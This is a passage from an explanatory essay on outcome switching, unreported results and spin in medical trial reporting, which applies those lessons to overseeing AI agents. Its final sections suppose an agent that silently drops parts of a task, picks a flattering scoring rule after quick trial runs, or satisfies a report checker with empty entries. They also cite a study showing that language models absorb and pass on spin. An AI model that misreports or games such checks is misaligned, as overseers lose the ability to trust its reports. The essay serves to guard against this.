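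| Journal | Trials | Declared primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

Thirteen of the 67 trials left out a declared primary outcome. The articles reported only 55% of declared secondary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without disclosing that they were new. The count of 58 faulty trials sounds worse than these details because one missing secondary outcome was enough for the team to send a letter. The team did not judge whether any discrepancy changed a trial's conclusion.

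*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted, and the *BMJ* issued a formal correction to one trial. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and that it lacked the space to report every outcome, though its articles each included about three undeclared outcomes. It also said that any interested reader could compare an article with the registry, which took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

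The editors of *Annals* objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. CONSORT allows for such reasons, but the articles rarely gave any. As Prieto and colleagues stress, a discrepancy isn't proof of bias. They cite a review of 600 trials that found a plan on record for only 123, and judged 110 of those free of this bias in their primary outcome. But they also cite a 2009 study in which 19 of the 23 changes that could be assessed favoured a statistically significant result, and a 2019 study in which trials with a changed primary outcome reported larger effects.

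Even moderate switching does a lot of damage. Suppose that in the example with 100 treatments, a third of the researchers whose declared outcome shows no benefit quietly replace it with any other outcome that does. About ten more useless treatments and one more working one are then reported as beneficial, and the reader's total falls from 14 to about 5.

Corrections can take decades. The journal that published Study 329 attached an expression of concern to the article only in 2025, after a critic sued the publisher (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). Paxil's maker had agreed years earlier to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents.

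### Registries with missing results

Prieto and colleagues' review suggests that outcome switching remains common. The largest analysis they cite, from 2023, estimated that about a third of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* reviewed 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Researchers had registered only 13 in advance, and only four of those reported a single primary outcome that matched the registered one.

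Many researchers never post their results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report results to ClinicalTrials.gov had not done so. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It has also sent formal notices of noncompliance, including two in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

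A European Union law that took effect in 2022 requires drug trials to report results within a year of ending. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* reports that, of the first 234 trials to fall due, 116 reported on time, 20 reported late and 98 published nothing substantive. His team also found 47 documents filed as results that omitted a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. Regulators had apparently never looked inside the files. In the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), the regulators say that the agency, the member states and the European Commission share responsibility for checking the quality of results. They promise more reminders and better monitoring.

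### The same result in kinder words

A researcher who reports the declared outcome faithfully can still steer readers with the rest of the summary. Medical researchers call it *spin* when reporting makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results show. Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, measured its effect on experts. They took abstracts from cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on the primary outcome but whose conclusions were slanted in the treatment's favour. They rewrote each abstract without the slant, kept it to nearly the same length, and replaced the treatments' names with neutral labels.

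One original concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the rewritten version concluded that it was not more effective. Both gave the same figures for the primary outcome, but the rewritten one added that slightly more patients had died on treatment A (35.4% against 33.5%). The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of selection, wording and some conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

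One group of 150 clinicians each read an abstract with spin, and another 150 each read one without. They rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports average ratings of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

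Most of these readers stayed sceptical. If the ratings followed a bell curve with the spread this interval implies, the share above the midpoint of the scale would have risen from about 23% to 31%, so the slant would have changed the verdict of perhaps one clinician in 12. The clinicians also rated the slanted abstracts less rigorous and were keener to read the full article, which suggests some of them noticed a problem.

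Readers without medical training may be easier to steer. In *three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin in health news* (2019), patients and caregivers rated treatments 1.7 to 2.3 points higher after reading news stories with spin. AI readers can be even easier to steer. In *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), Yun, Zhang and colleagues gave the cancer abstracts to 22 language models, which rated the treatments an average of 3.38 points higher when the abstracts had spin. When the researchers told the models to look for spin before rating the treatment, the difference fell to 1.14. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The models also carried the slant into plain-language summaries, so an overseer who has a second AI system summarize her agent's reports may still get the agent's slant.

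Registration has not ended spin. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in the abstract's conclusions in 48% of 93 reports of heart trials without a significant benefit on the primary outcome. A rule about wording is also hard to write. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* notes that estimates of how common spin is vary, partly because it is hard to tell a balanced presentation from a misleading one. Requiring writers to add a warning may not help either. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, clinicians who saw a limitations section were about as confident in the results as those who didn't (4.4 against 4.6 out of 10).

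### Declaring an agent's outcomes

An overseer can apply the same method as a trial registry by recording what she will judge before her agent starts work, somewhere the agent can't edit. If the researcher in Suh and colleagues' example had recorded all six families of models and her scoring rule before the run, the report would have had blanks for the four families her agent dropped, and she wouldn't have needed the expertise to ask about them. The agent could still drop a family for a good reason, as CONSORT allows, but it would have to disclose the change.

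A program could do in seconds the comparison that took the COMPare team hours, if the declaration is exact. If the researcher asked only for "accuracy", her agent could choose among scoring rules, much as a trial team can choose its result by choosing among the eight definitions of bleeding. She could prevent this by registering the scoring program itself.

Timing matters more with an agent than with a medical trial because an agent can run a small test in minutes, see which measure looks best, and then suggest it as the primary outcome. To rule this out, the overseer needs a complete log of what the agent ran before the declaration, or she has to choose the outcome without its advice. The second method works even for facts that already exist. For example, an agent may have read about a hosting company's past outages, but if the manager decides on her own to ask for the longest one, the agent's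 knowledge can't influence her choice.

Much of what agents propose has no outcome that could be declared in advance. The manager can't settle by measurement whether a cancellation fee matters more to her than a slow help desk, and she will probably move her records only once, so she can't test the decision on hundreds of cases. She still has to read the agent's account of whatever it did measure. She can reduce that account's influence by looking at the declared results first, just as reading the product reviews first weakened the summary's effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

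Doctors had to rely on editors and regulators to enforce the rules, and the editors were ruling on complaints about their own decisions. A manager overseeing an agent can send back an incomplete report herself. But outsiders could audit the journals because the registry and the articles were public. A firm's agent reports usually aren't, so if the manager gets tired and starts approving reports with blanks, nobody may notice. Software could reject such reports before they reach her, but it would have to check that each entry contains an actual result. Otherwise, the agent could satisfy it with the equivalent of Europe's 47 empty documents.
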